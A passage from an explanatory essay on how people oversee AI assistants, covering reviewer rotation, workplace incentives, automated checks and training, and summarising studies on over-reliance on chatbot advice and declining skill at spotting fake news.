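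Besides relieving boredom, rotation can give reviewers practice if some of the work is unassisted. A reviewer who spends one day a week writing summaries herself gets better practice at finding what matters in a file, and the insurer could compare her summaries with the assistant's. But she would write far fewer summaries in that time than the assistant would. Rotation on an agent's long job also means that a new overseer has to learn what the agent has done so far.

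An employer can also remove reasons to skip checking. Mitchell and colleagues recommend dropping targets that reward volume and assigning oversight to people who don't benefit from an approval. Warnings may not be enough to offset the harm done by the insurance reviewer's five o'clock deadline for 200 summaries.

Software can take over some checks entirely. A simple program could confirm that every date and sum in a summary appears in the claim file, as reliably for the last summary of the day as for the first. The reviewer would then have more time for errors that need judgement, such as a missing exclusion. But the errors left for her would be rarer and harder to see, another example of Bainbridge's irony.

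### Training

Short lessons about AI seem to do little to help people catch misleading outputs. In *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, Puppart and Aru (2025) gave some high-school seniors a text about how ChatGPT works, where it fails and how to use it. The students then solved mathematical puzzles with ChatGPT's recommendations, half of which were wrong. They adopted 52.1% of the wrong ones, and the text didn't reduce this reliance.

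Longer practice with AI can also fail to teach a skill. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, Rani, Danry and colleagues (2026) followed 67 people for four weeks. In each of three sessions, participants judged whether four news items, each a headline with an image, were real or fake. They then discussed the same items with a chatbot based on GPT-4o and judged them again. Finally, they judged new items on their own. The researchers had checked the chatbot beforehand and removed items it misjudged, so its advice was meant to be right.

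The conversations raised people's accuracy on the items they discussed by an average of 21 percentage points. People changed their minds in 81% of conversations when they had started out wrong, but almost never when they had started out right.

But they didn't get better at judging news by themselves. Their accuracy at the start of the last session was 6.8 points lower than at the start of the first, a difference that could be due to chance. On the new items at the end of each session, their accuracy fell by a statistically significant 15.3 points between the first session and the last.

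Almost all of that fall came from people mistaking fake items for real ones. Their accuracy on real items stayed about the same. They therefore caught fewer fakes but raised about as many false alarms, which means their sensitivity declined.

The study doesn't show that the chatbot caused the decline, because everyone used it and no comparison group judged the same number of items without help. Participants may have been tired or bored by the end of a 40-minute session, particularly the third one. Rani and colleagues consider fatigue a possible cause, along with short-term dependence on the AI. The partial recovery at the start of each new session is consistent with both explanations. Of the 105 people who began the study, 38 dropped out or failed attention checks.

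The participants were also learning to judge news with the help of a reliable AI, whereas the insurance reviewer has to judge the AI itself. People who use a chatbot that is always right get no practice at catching its mistakes, and they may learn that checking is unnecessary.

How the chatbot helps may matter. The researchers told MIT News that the style of interaction determines whether an AI acts "as a coach, versus as a crutch." In conversations about fake items, guiding questions correlated with better accuracy before AI help (0.46), while giving the answer at the start correlated with worse accuracy (−0.31). The researchers tested many such strategies and assigned none of them at random, so some of these correlations may be coincidental.

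During the conversations, guiding questions had a weak negative correlation with accuracy (−0.18). If that pattern is real, an insurer that wants its reviewers to learn would have to accept more mistakes in the meantime. It could limit the harm by having them practice on old claims, where it already knows the right answer and no claimant is waiting for a decision.
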